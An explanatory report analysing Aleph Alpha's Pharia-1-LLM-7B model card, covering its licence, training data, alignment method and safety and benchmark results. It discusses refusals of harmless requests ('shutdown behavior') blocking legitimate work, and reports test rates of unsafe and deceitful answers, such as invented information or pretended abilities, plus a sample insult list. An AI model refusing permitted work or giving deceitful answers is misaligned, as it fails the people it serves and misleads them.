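# Aleph Alpha's Pharia-1-LLM Model Card and the EU AI Act (August 2024)

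## The August 2024 release and what the models were meant for

Pharia-1-LLM-7B is a family of two language models that the German company Aleph Alpha released in August 2024. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). With further training, it can answer questions, summarize documents or hold a conversation. Each Pharia model has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They were small even for 2024, and small models are quick and cheap to run.

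Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control (the control model) follows instructions but had no safety training. Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control-aligned (the aligned model) is the control model after further training on preferences and safety examples. Aleph Alpha describes both in a single model card, a developer's document on a model's intended use, training, test results and limits. The card is on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. It matters more than most model cards because the researchers behind the OSAI Index, which rates how open AI models are, found no preprint or peer-reviewed paper on Pharia-1. After the card, the fullest account of the models is the company blog post *Introducing Pharia-1-LLM*.

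### The company and the launch

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in 2019. The Heidelberg company sells to businesses and public authorities, and before Pharia it offered a family of models called Luminous. In November 2023 it announced funding of 470 million euros. According to The Decoder's *German AI startup Aleph Alpha unveils new AI stack*, only 110 million of that was equity. Another 300 million was research funding for a new subsidiary, Aleph Alpha Research, which later developed the Pharia models, and the remaining 60 million was order commitments.

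By the summer of 2024, Aleph Alpha had shifted its focus from models to the software around them. Andrulis had said a few months earlier that developing a new large language model was not worthwhile, according to heise's *PhariaAI*. The company's main launch in August was PhariaAI, a software package that lets an organization build, run and monitor its own AI applications in the cloud or in its own data centre. Pharia-1 was one of the language models customers could choose within it, alongside models from other providers such as Meta. The first public customer was the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which wanted its F13 system to help state employees analyse documents, process applications and evaluate data, heise reported. Within two weeks of the launch, Bergen (2024) described the company as leaving the race to build powerful generative models.

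Aleph Alpha continued to make some models. *Aleph Alpha* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, covers a new one, Kolibri, for public administration and industry. In September 2026 the company agreed to merge with the Canadian firm Cohere, and the combined company will keep Cohere's name, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026).

The release took about a week. The file history of Aleph Alpha's *Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control* shows that an employee uploaded the control model on 21 August 2024. The public launch, together with PhariaAI, followed on 26 August, according to *Aleph Alpha launches PhariaAI* (Nemitz, 2024). A day later the company added a second copy of the control model in a format that the widely used Transformers software library can load, as the history of Aleph Alpha's *Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control-hf* (2024) shows. The card now links to that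 copy, so its text has changed slightly since launch day.

The joint model card is on the control model's page, and the aligned model's page has only a sentence linking to it. Aleph Alpha's product documentation, *Overview*, also directs readers to Hugging Face for the card.

Compliance was a large part of the sales pitch. In its press release, Aleph Alpha called the models well suited to large organizations because it had trained them in full compliance with EU and national rules, including copyright and data protection law. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general regulation on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, the month of the launch, but its obligations start in stages. Aleph Alpha therefore describes the Act in the model card as legislation with "forthcoming obligations", which it took into account as far as it could foresee them.

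### Why there are two models

In the model card's passage on harmful language, Aleph Alpha uses "control", the word in the models' names, as another word for "instruct", the usual label for a model that has learned to follow instructions. It describes such a model as one that prioritizes the information in the request. This suits the customers Aleph Alpha had in mind, such as a company that supplies a contract and wants an answer drawn from it, at the length it asked for.

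Aleph Alpha's researchers gave the aligned model preference training, which makes answers marked as good more likely and answers marked as bad less likely. The model's answers then became longer and more generic, and it followed specific instructions, such as a desired length, less closely, although its scores on common tests of instruction-following improved. Aleph Alpha therefore kept both versions. It recommends the control model for summarization and extraction (pulling particular facts from a document), and the aligned model for chatbots and virtual assistants, where safety and a conversational manner matter more. The model card also recommends the aligned model for chat. According to the card, the control model is flexible but may need safety measures specific to the application.

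The company included the safety examples in the same round of training as the preferences, and did not release a version that had one without the other. A customer who wants short, obedient summaries therefore ends up with the control model, which had no safety training, even though the customer chose it for its brevity. This probably matters little if the finished application's only input is the firm's own invoices. It matters a good deal more if members of the public can write to it, since the control model gave unsafe answers far more often in the company's own tests.

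Aleph Alpha trained both models on text in seven languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Dutch. It tested them in only the first four. It advertises them as particularly strong in German, French and Spanish, and in automotive and engineering vocabulary.

### Permitted uses, prohibited uses and access

Aleph Alpha intends both models as components of larger AI systems, not as finished products. In the card, it gives an open-ended list of tasks that includes generating, classifying, summarizing and labelling text, and answering questions about it. It also notes that an application might need further adaptation of the model, or extra components, to guard against unwanted output.

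In the model card, Aleph Alpha prohibits any illegal use of the models. It also lists specific prohibited uses, most of which would be unlawful anyway: terrorism, violence, human trafficking, sexual solicitation, harassment, discrimination, malicious code, breaches of sanctions or export controls, and activities that risk death or harm, including those related to military or nuclear applications.

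Aleph Alpha states that it does not inspect or log the requests customers send to its servers, and does not train on them. This privacy promise is valuable to a ministry or a bank, but it makes enforcement harder. The company says it reviews possible violations and may close accounts, have published content removed or claim damages, and it offers an appeals procedure. Without a record of requests, however, it has to rely largely on complaints and on what becomes public. It has even less information when a copy of the model runs on someone else's machines.

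There are three ways to get at the models:

- Through the Intelligence Layer, a programming library of Aleph Alpha's, once the company has approved the user's account.
- Through an installation in the customer's own data centre or cloud. The customer receives the weights and the code, and may use them commercially.
- Through a free download from Hugging Face, under the Open Aleph License.

These are open-weights models because anyone can download the trained parameters, but the licence allows only a narrow range of uses. In the model card, Aleph Alpha describes the licence as one for non-commercial research and education. The full text, the *Open Aleph License 1.0*, also covers personal projects and non-profit work, and it expressly allows people to test the models and publish their findings for research purposes. But anyone who passes on a modified version must mark the changes, supply the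 source code and license the result free of charge on the same terms.

The stricter condition is that the use be "Non-Administrative". Governments, public administrations, law enforcement agencies and courts may not use the downloaded models at all, nor may any other body that exercises public authority or is organized under public law. Schools, universities and public research institutes are exempt for teaching, learning and research. The condition appears in the short licence notice that Aleph Alpha (2024) placed among the model's files, but not in the card's summary of the licence, so an official who read only the card could easily miss it.

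Businesses and public authorities were Aleph Alpha's main customers, and the licence bars both from using the free version in their work. A city administration that wanted to try Pharia-1 on its own files would have needed a contract with the company. The restriction makes sense as a way to protect sales, but it also means the free release was most useful to people who were never going to buy the product, especially academics.

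### Who has to make the models safe

Aleph Alpha says in the card that neither model is safe to release to users as it stands. It explains that a foundation model contains no content filters, so whoever builds an application has to add the ones it needs. It says builders should also check the model's output adequately, tell end users they are dealing with an AI, and avoid unsupervised use in high-stakes settings. The company encourages builders of larger deployments to track systematic biases themselves.

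Aleph Alpha says it works with the customer to tailor alignment and risk mitigation to each user-facing application, and that it expects both sides to train the models further on the customer's own data. This applies particularly to the control model, which it calls "not safety-aligned at all".

This division of duties is defensible because the developer of a general component cannot know whether it will be used to sort spare parts or advise patients, and a filter that suits one use may be useless for the other. But the arrangement assumes a customer with a contract. A student or charity that downloads the weights takes on the same duties without help from the company's engineers, and the licence provides the models "as is", with no warranty that they are fit for any purpose.

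Near its end, the model card lists risks that developers have to guard against, under six headings: harmful language, systemic biases, outdated knowledge, political bias, users mistaking the model for a human, and other errors. Each heading has a sample request and a model's answer. For harmful language, the request is "How can I best insult my neighbor?" The model replied that insults are a great way to show dislike and offered five suggestions, including calling the neighbour stupid and making fun of the neighbour's possessions. It complied at once, with no hint that the request might be a poor idea, though these suggestions would do little harm. Aleph Alpha's remedies are more careful prompts, a model trained to keep an appropriate tone, and further checks in the application.

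The example under "other errors" is an arithmetic mistake. Asked for the square root of 2,929,283,734, the model answered that it was approximately 481. The correct answer is about 54,123, more than a hundred times larger, yet the model gave the wrong figure in the same even tone as a right one. A filter for offensive language would not catch this error. An application that needs arithmetic has to do it outside the model.

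Both examples are single anecdotes, and the company does not state which of the two models produced them. This omission matters because one card covers both models. Insults from the control model would be unsurprising, since it had no safety training, but insults from the aligned model would mean that its safety training missed a fairly obvious case.

### "Without the risk of shutdown behavior"

One sentence at the top of the card is hard to reconcile with this caution. Aleph Alpha writes that customers can adapt the control model's answers to their own preferences, and concludes that the model is "suitable for critical applications without the risk of shutdown behavior". The phrase recurs almost word for word in the blog post and the press release, but the company does not define it in any of the three.

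"Shutdown" probably means refusals here rather than a service going offline, since the sentence is about adapting a model's answers. A model with safety training sometimes declines a request, even a harmless one that merely looks dangerous, and an application that depends on the answer then stops working. A later card, Aleph Alpha's *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft*, for a family of models built on Meta's Llama 3.1, gives some support for this reading. There the company calls one model "suitable for sensitive applications without the risk of over-refusal", which is nearly the same sentence, but with "over-refusal" as a clearer term than "shutdown". Hugging Face's listing for the family, Aleph Alpha's *Llama-3.1-8B TFree HAT*, was last updated on 22 October 2025, more than a year after the Pharia launch.

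This is an inference from similar wording, and the later model had preference training, which the company says it aimed at helpfulness, while the control model had none. The parallel helps clarify what "shutdown behavior" means, but it does not show that leaving out safety training is the only way to avoid that behavior. If anything, it suggests that there are other ways.

If the company meant refusals, the claim makes sense for some work. An investigator who needs a summary of a violent case file, for example, cannot use a model that refuses to process violent content. But Aleph Alpha reports no refusal rate for either model, so customers cannot tell how often the aligned model refuses or whether the control model ever does. Later in the same card, the company advises additional guardrails for any use in high-stakes environments or for critical decisions. The two statements are compatible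 only if a "critical application" already includes the customer's own filters and a person who checks the results. In the press release, Aleph Alpha repeated the promise about critical applications but omitted the advice about guardrails.

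## How the models were trained and aligned

Aleph Alpha's researchers first pre-trained a base model to predict the next token of a text. They then made the control model from it by instruction tuning, which is further training on example requests and answers. The aligned model went through the same stages, followed by preference training. The model card is the main source on the data and the blog post on the procedure, but the two differ on the method used for preference training.

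### Web pages

Aleph Alpha took most of its web text from public datasets derived from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It also scraped some pages itself but does not state which or how many.

The company first removed duplicates, since a text that appears on a hundred sites would otherwise count a hundred times. To catch exact copies in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, it used a Bloom filter, a compact record of the documents already processed. For Portuguese and Dutch, it compared web addresses and used MinHash, which also catches near-copies, such as the same article with a different page header. Near-copies could therefore remain more easily in the first five languages.

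Aleph Alpha then filtered the documents for quality. It automatically stripped headers and footers and dropped documents that fell outside hand-set limits on measurements such as length, average word length, repeated phrases, the share of capital letters and the share of sentences ending in an ellipsis. The company also dropped documents containing characters from alphabets such as Cyrillic, Arabic or Hebrew. Taken literally, this rule would remove a German article that gives a Russian author's name in its original spelling. The filters catch menus, spam and garbled text, but not false claims in well-formed text. Aleph Alpha lists the measurements without the limits, so nobody else can repeat the filtering exactly.

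Finally, the company excluded 4.58 million of the most popular websites of certain types, including pornography, online shops, social networks and forums, to reduce harmful content and personal data. This is a blunt but sensible measure, since forums and social networks contain many names and private details. But it doesn't exclude pages such as a sports club's contact page or a court report in a local newspaper, and the card mentions no step that masked personal details on the remaining pages.

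Aleph Alpha later added a step to mask personal details. Hartel and Dürr's *Sauerkraut, Not Burgers* describes a newer pipeline for German text that replaces email addresses, phone numbers, bank account numbers and other such details with placeholders. A model trained on the masked text scored 5 percentage points lower on tests of handling these details and about the same on everything else.

Aleph Alpha does not name the public datasets it used, but one was probably RedPajama-V2, documented in *RedPajama* (2024). RedPajama-V2 covers the same five languages that Aleph Alpha deduplicated with a Bloom filter, and its makers also used a Bloom filter to flag exact copies. Its newest pages date from April 2023, the cutoff for Pharia's data. Aleph Alpha's list of filters also includes many of the measurements supplied with each RedPajama-V2 document. This evidence is circumstantial, but the match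 is close. If Aleph Alpha did use the dataset, it would have had to assess the privacy risk itself, because the makers of RedPajama-V2 did not analyse how much personal information it contained.

### Books, laws and code, and the two phases

Aleph Alpha added what it calls structured datasets to the web pages. These contain openly accessible textbooks, legislation, program code and scientific texts, mostly in English and German. Aleph Alpha does not name the datasets or give their sizes.

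In the first phase of pre-training, the base model made one pass through 4.7 trillion tokens. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. This penalty is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 100%, and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the penalty.

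The second phase added 3 trillion tokens. Aleph Alpha writes in its blog post that it decided on this phase after the first had ended, because more high-quality English data had become available. The model card's description of the phases as "two consecutive curriculum steps" sounds as if both were planned in advance. The researchers tried several data mixtures, and combined the new English text with non-English text from the first phase to keep the model from losing its other languages.

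Aleph Alpha had planned to find good settings on a small model and scale them up using a set of rules called Maximal Update Parametrization, but training at full size became severely unstable. It instead used the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) from Meta's Llama 2, and lowered it ad hoc about 350,000 steps into the first phase.

Aleph Alpha gives April 2023 as the cutoff for all the training data, so the English text in the second phase was new to the company but not necessarily recent. In the card's example of outdated knowledge, a model names 2020 as the warmest year in human history, although 2023 was warmer.

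### What the language table adds up to

The card contains a breakdown of the web data by language. The last column below, which is not in the card, gives each share as it follows from the printed token counts:

| Language | Tokens (billions) | Stated share | Recalculated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,970 | 66.74% | 66.15% |
| Spanish | 474.20 | 9.76% | 10.56% |
| German | 378.22 | 8.50% | 8.42% |
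| French | 373.86 | 8.40% | 8.33% |
| Italian | 219.44 | 4.93% | 4.89% |
| Portuguese | 49.54 | 1.11% | 1.10% |
| Dutch | 24.85 | 0.56% | 0.55% |

The Spanish row does not fit the others. Its printed count of 474.20 billion tokens would make the Spanish share higher than stated and every other share slightly lower. A count of 434.20 billion would bring the total to 4,450.11 billion and match all seven printed percentages, so the printed count probably has one wrong digit.

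The corrected total, about 4.45 trillion tokens, is far below the 7.7 trillion of the whole training. The second phase reused text from the first, so the 7.7 trillion counts some tokens twice, and the difference of 3.25 trillion can't be taken as the size of the structured datasets. The table may also describe only the first phase, since its total is just under that phase's 4.7 trillion tokens. If so, the card has no breakdown of the English text that prompted the second phase.

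German, French and Spanish, the models' advertised strengths, together make up about 27% of the web data in the table. The German share of all the training data could be higher than 8.5%, because the structured datasets were largely English and German, or lower, because the second phase added more English. Hartel and Dürr report that in later experiments at the company, a German share of 20% gave the best results on its German tests.

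The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is more clearly suited to German. Aleph Alpha measured an average of 2.01 tokens per German word, compared with 2.24 for Meta's Llama 3.1. For English, it measured 1.63 tokens per word, compared with Llama's 1.41. Since a model's running cost rises with the number of tokens, Pharia has an advantage on German text regardless of how much German it was trained on.

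### What "carefully curated" means

Aleph Alpha describes the training data as "carefully curated" in the model card, the blog post and its product documentation. The company used software to remove duplicates, odd-looking text and several million websites, and it chose a set of structured sources. It states that it did no further curation, so the phrase does not mean that people read and selected the documents. Much of the cleaning resembles the filtering that other developers applied to Common Crawl.

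Without the names of the datasets, outsiders cannot check what the models were trained on. The OSAI Index's *Pharia* entry reports finding no specific list of the pre-training data and no datasheet, a standard form for documenting a dataset. It also reports finding the software library that Aleph Alpha says it used for training, but no code specific to Pharia.

The card also doesn't explain how Aleph Alpha detected opt-outs. EU copyright law lets website owners opt their content out of text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. Aleph Alpha writes only that any mining "by us" complies with the relevant directive. Much of the text came from ready-made collections, so it would also help to know whether the company checked how their makers had treated opt-outs.

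Aleph Alpha gave more detail about training data in the card for its later Llama-based models. The card breaks the pre-training data down into 70% English text, 7% German text, 5% mathematics and 18% code, and names the outside models that generated the synthetic examples. *Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb* (Burns, Parcalabescu et al., 2025) describes how the company built a German dataset from Common Crawl, an existing public collection called FineWeb2 and synthetic text. On opt-outs, however, the later card only repeats the same sentence about the directive.

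### Instruction tuning

Aleph Alpha instruction-tuned the base model in two rounds. The first round made about five passes over roughly 640,000 examples in English, German, Spanish and French, including single requests and longer conversations. The second made three passes over only 3,200 harder examples, all in English.

Finishing the training in English was an odd choice for a model marketed for its German, French and Spanish. The effect may have been small, since the model processed 9,600 examples in the second round, counting repeats, compared with 3.2 million in the first. But Aleph Alpha published no comparison of the model before and after the second round, so it is unknown whether, or how much, that round weakened the other languages.

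The examples came from datasets whose terms allow commercial use, from the company's own work and from suppliers. The company names none of them. It says it removed information about the people who created the data, such as EXIF data. Cameras store EXIF data in image files, so it is unclear why a text model's training data would have contained it.

### The safety examples

For the preference training, Aleph Alpha used judgements by people and language models of which answers were good. When an early version began to repeat parts of its answers, the researchers collected repetitive answers and added them as bad examples.

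Aleph Alpha also added a safety dataset to teach the model to reject unsafe requests. It used safe answers as positive examples and unsafe answers from the control model as negative ones. For instance, if the control model had answered a request for ways to insult a neighbour with a list of insults, that list could have become a negative example and a polite refusal a positive one.

Using the control model's own mistakes makes sense because training then targets answers the model really gives. However, the researchers could only collect failures on requests they had thought to try. Aleph Alpha does not state how many safety examples there were, which kinds of harm they covered or who wrote the safe answers. It also does not give the examples' languages, so it is unclear whether the model learned to refuse in German from German examples or generalized from English ones.

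### DPO or KTO?

In the model card, Aleph Alpha writes that it aligned the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), but gives no settings. In the blog post, it instead names Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), with a learning rate of 1e-6 and a beta of 0.1.

Both methods compare the model in training with a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it was before this stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted a simpler way to train on preferences. The usual approach was to train a separate reward model to score answers, and then to adjust the language model by reinforcement learning until its answers scored well. The authors showed that the score can be written in terms of the language model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the request and is expensive to compute. When two answers to the same request are compared,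 that term cancels out. This is why DPO needs pairs. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the reference copy. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all examples, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the reference. At the start the two models are identical, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls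 to 0.63 at a $\beta$ of 0.1.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for pairs. They borrowed from prospect theory, the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO scores each answer separately:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}, \qquad L_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\right]$$

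$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

$r$ measures how much more likely the answer has become since the start of this stage, and the reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted overall. The loss falls when $r$ rises above $z_0$ for a good answer or falls below it for a bad one. If the model drifts from the reference indiscriminately, $z_0$ also rises, so the loss improves little. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count, respectively, and $\lambda_y$ is the weight for the current example.

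The difference mainly affects what data is needed. KTO can train on a repetitive answer marked as bad, whereas DPO also needs a better answer to the same request. Either method could use the safety examples if each unsafe answer had a safe counterpart, but Aleph Alpha does not say whether this was the case. Anyone repeating the training would need to know this before collecting data.

Developers using KTO must also choose how to balance good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving bad examples more total weight may work better when the priority is avoiding harm, such as toxic language. Aleph Alpha publishes neither the weights nor the number of examples of each kind, so the blog post's account, though fuller, is still incomplete.

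Aleph Alpha more likely used KTO than DPO to align the models. It refers to KTO three times in the blog post, gives settings for it, and describes the safety data as positive and negative examples, which is the format KTO uses. The settings alone are inconclusive. The beta of 0.1 is the default that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO, but the learning rate is a fifth of their KTO default and twice the usual rate for DPO.

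Aleph Alpha does not appear to have corrected either document. The blog post still named KTO in June 2026. The file history of Aleph Alpha's *Pharia-1-LLM-7B-control-aligned* (2024) shows no changes between launch day and May 2025 to the aligned model's own page, which only links to the joint card. Aleph Alpha's *Model variants*, part of the product documentation, mentions only "additional alignment training", which could describe either method.

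## What the safety and capability tests found

Aleph Alpha tested the Pharia models on its own private requests and on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. It compared them with two downloadable models of similar size, also from 2024: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 from the French company Mistral.

Experts in the relevant fields wrote the private requests. Human annotators and another company's language model then graded the answers from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (exceptionally relevant and accurate), with marks taken off for answers in the wrong language. They also recorded yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an answer was concise. The annotators did not know which model had written an answer, which was a sensible precaution because Aleph Alpha was testing its own model. But Aleph Alpha does not name the judging model or state how many answers people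 graded, how it combined the human and model grades, or how often they agreed.

### Unsafe and deceitful answers

For the safety test, the company used requests that tempt a model into an unsafe answer. An answer counted as unsafe if it was harmful, likely to offend or useful for doing harm. It counted as deceitful if it contained lies or invented information, or if the model pretended to abilities it lacked, such as booking a hotel. Aleph Alpha reports these results:

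| Measure | Control | Aligned | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 35.0% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Deceitful answers | 5.1% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Quality (1 to 5) | 3.27 | 4.14 | 4.47 | 4.30 |

The aligned model's preference training, which included safety examples, made a large difference. Unsafe and deceitful answers both fell by about three quarters.

The aligned model compares less well with other companies' models. Aleph Alpha writes that Llama was least prone to unsafe output but was "closely followed" by Mistral's model and the aligned model. The aligned model gave unsafe answers three times as often as Llama, so "closely" is fair only in comparison with the control model's 35%. A company choosing a chatbot for the public would be choosing among the other three models. On 1,000 requests like these, it could expect about 89 unsafe answers from the aligned model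 and 30 from Llama.

The card does not give the number of requests, but 237 is the smallest number of answers per model that could produce all eight percentages. In that case, 21 of the aligned model's answers and 7 of Llama's would be unsafe. This is only an inference, because larger numbers could also fit. If it is right, the margins of error are wide, roughly 6% to 13% for the aligned model and 1% to 6% for Llama. Chance would still be unlikely to explain the gap between those two, but it could explain the gap between the aligned model and Mistral's.

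### Gaps in the safety results

Aleph Alpha did not publish the requests, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge how hard it was. The test also does not separate unsafe answers by severity, so a rude remark counts the same as working instructions for a crime.

The company also doesn't give safety results by language, a serious gap for a model it markets for its German, French and Spanish. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of multilingual models, warns that safety does not transfer well across languages. Salamandra's developers therefore tested safety in English, Spanish and Catalan. A German ministry cannot tell from the single figure of 8.9% how the aligned model would handle a dangerous request in German.

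Without a refusal rate, the unsafe rate is also harder to interpret, because a useless model that refused everything would give no unsafe answers.

Aleph Alpha reports no test of dangerous capabilities, such as whether the models could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer system. Models this small probably posed less risk than the largest models of 2024. But anyone can download the control model, which has no safety training.

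### What alignment cost

Aleph Alpha also asked the models for answers of a particular length. It measured the error as the difference between the actual and requested length, as a percentage of the requested length. The average error was 70% for the control model and 139% for the aligned model. An answer that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so some of the aligned model's answers must have been more than twice as long as requested.

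The control model did best of the four on this test, as the company says, but its average miss was 70%, not far from Llama's 73% and the 76% for Mistral's model. A miss that large is a poor fit for the advertised "length-controlled responses".

Alignment also reduced the share of answers that graders considered concise, from 97.3% to 91.9% on general requests and from 91.9% to 81.8% on engineering requests. The share of answers that followed every instruction rose from 52.7% to 56.8% on general requests but fell from 81.8% to 77.7% on engineering requests. Quality scores fell by about 0.1 points in German on both sets and rose slightly in English.

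In its blog post, Aleph Alpha attributes the wordiness to more synthetic data in the training sets and to the tendency of automatic judges to favour long answers. This explanation is plausible. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models for the German public sector, cites research that found the same bias in such judges. Aleph Alpha trained the aligned model partly on the preferences of language models, so it could have learned the bias from them. However, the company published no experiment that separates the two causes, such as training a version only on human preferences.

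### The capability claims

Aleph Alpha claims that the control model's answers "match the performance of leading open-source models" with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One test of this is AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an automatic judge picks the better of two models' answers to the same request. A win rate of 50% means the two models performed equally well. The company translated the English requests into German, French and Spanish.

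In German, the control model won 55.5% of comparisons with Mistral's model and 41.2% of those with Llama. In French and Spanish, it narrowly beat Mistral's model and won about 40% of comparisons with Llama. In English, it won only 26.9% against Mistral's model and 29.2% against Llama. The claim therefore holds only against Mistral's model, and only in German, French and Spanish. Adjusting the scores for answer length narrows the gap with Llama, but the control model still loses to it in all four languages.

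The aligned model did worse than the control model in seven of the eight comparisons, all except English against Llama. This is odd, because the company writes in its blog post that preference training improved scores on common instruction-tuning benchmarks, which it does not name.

Pharia does better in the company's own grading. On general requests in German, the control model scored 3.10 and Llama 3.08, so the company writes that its model "outperforms" Llama. A lead of 0.02 on a five-point scale, with no margin of error reported, is better described as a tie. In English, the control model scored 3.55, the lowest of the four models.

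The card's public benchmarks show larger differences. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions with four options, so guessing alone scores about 25%. GSM8K has school-level arithmetic problems in words, HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, and ARC has school science questions. These are some of the scores, as percentages:

| Benchmark | Control | Aligned | Llama | Mistral |
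|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 52.5 | 65.9 | 62.4 |
| MMLU, German | 42.8 | 48.8 | 58.9 | 53.7 |
| MMLU engineering | 40.1 | 43.1 | 62.4 | 59.5 |
| MMLU engineering, German | 38.9 | 42.6 | 52.9 | 53.3 |
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 16.3 | 57.3 | 48.8 |
| HellaSwag, German | 48.7 | 63.3 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, German | 48.6 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 47.5 |

The engineering scores are hard to reconcile with the claim, which Aleph Alpha repeats in its product documentation, that the control model "excels" in automotive and engineering applications. On the engineering part of MMLU, it scored 22 points below Llama. On the company's private engineering requests, it nearly tied with Llama (3.60 against 3.62 in German, 4.00 against 4.01 in English) and beat Mistral's model. Both results could be right, since a model can write a decent answer to an engineering request and still fail an engineering exam.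 But matching Llama on these requests doesn't show that the model excels at engineering, and the card has no separate automotive results.

The weakest result was on GSM8K, where the control model solved 1.4% of the problems and Llama solved 57.3%. The aligned model solved 16.3%, still less than a third of Llama's score. Preference training seems unlikely to have taught it arithmetic, so the answer format may explain part of the control model's low score.

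The claim of better token efficiency holds in German, where Pharia uses fewer tokens per word than Llama and 21% fewer than Mistral's model. In French, also advertised as a strength, it uses slightly more than Llama. Because the saving is per word, a wordy answer from the aligned model can easily cancel it.

### The company's case against benchmarks

The model card did not include the general benchmarks at launch. NickyHavoc (2024), a member of Aleph Alpha's Hugging Face team, added them two days later, on 28 August 2024, in *Include general knowledge benchmarks*, without giving a reason.

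In the card, the company warns that such benchmarks are not strong indicators of performance in a particular use. It also says that the models "naturally would be expected to underperform" because it did not tailor them to these benchmarks. This could explain part of the gap, since developers can raise scores by training on material that resembles the test. In the blog post, Aleph Alpha argues further that scores depend on small details, that test questions leak into training data, and that the tasks are unlike real work.

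The last point is the most convincing. A legal question in MMLU might require a model to recall why a philosopher drew a distinction. A company is more likely to give the model a contract and a legal text and ask whether the contract satisfies the text. Dalerci and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that benchmarks often fail to measure what they are meant to. In their own tests on German administrative tasks, the best model varied by task.

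Benchmark noise and leaked test questions can't fully explain the gaps between Pharia and Llama. The company cites research in which reordering MMLU's answer options lowered a model's score by up to 8 percentage points, and in which some models scored up to 13 points lower on new problems written to resemble GSM8K. But the aligned model is 13 points behind Llama on MMLU and 41 points behind on GSM8K, and the control model is further behind on both.

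Aleph Alpha also relied on benchmarks itself when choosing Pharia's architecture and tokenizer. It trained trial models with 1 billion parameters and compared their scores on tests that included HellaSwag, Winogrande and ARC. All three tests are in the table that it later told readers not to take as a strong guide. Comparing trial versions of one model is a more modest use of benchmarks than predicting how a finished product will perform, but the company evidently found the scores informative.

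There is also some direct evidence on whether benchmarks track what people want. Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages*, compared the average benchmark scores of 17 models with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correlation was 0.775 in German and 0.716 in English, where 1 is perfect agreement. The models ranged from about 4 to 70 billion parameters and did not include Pharia. Agreement is probably weaker among models of the same size, and votes on casual chats are poor evidence of how well a model analyzes contracts. Still, a low average is a reason for concern, and the company's private tests can't replace these benchmarks because nobody else can run them.

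### Independent tests

Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, published *Teuken Model Card and multilingual benchmarks* to present its own 7-billion-parameter model, Teuken. The comparison includes the aligned Pharia model, and Teuken came first on the average of ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. That average covers 21 European languages, but Aleph Alpha trained Pharia on only seven of them. Fraunhofer left MMLU and GSM8K out of the average and acknowledges that Teuken has room to improve on both.

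Thellmann and colleagues, some of whom work at Fraunhofer, report the underlying figures for both Pharia models. Averaged over five benchmarks and all 21 languages, the aligned model scored 34.6% and the control model 33.3%, ranking 36th and 38th of 40 models. Llama scored 56.2%. The Romance languages are a fairer comparison because Pharia's training covered Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, leaving out only Romanian. On these five languages, the aligned model scored 45.0%, Mistral's model 54.4% and Llama 60.4%. The languages missing from Pharia's training therefore explain some of its low overall score, but probably not all of it.

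*EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025) later reported separate German results for a model labelled "Pharia-1-LLM-7B-C", which could mean either version. In German, the model beat Llama on ARC (60.6% against 53.4%) and HellaSwag (65.5% against 61.0%) but scored far lower on MMLU (45.1% against 61.2%). Aleph Alpha's own table shows the same pattern, so the model's strengths in German look real but narrow.

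Some caution is still warranted because German benchmarks are often machine translations of English ones. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) identifies word order as the main problem, especially in tasks in which a model completes a text. HellaSwag, one of the two tasks on which Pharia did best, is of this type.

The most damaging independent result is for following instructions, the control model's selling point. Martins and colleagues used IFEval, an English test with instructions that a program can check, such as including a certain keyword. Pharia scored 37.0%, Mistral's model 53.4% and Llama 77.8%. If the label refers to the control model, this undercuts the main reason for choosing it, at least in English. If it refers to the aligned model, the result fits the company's remark that preference training made the model less responsive to specific instructions.

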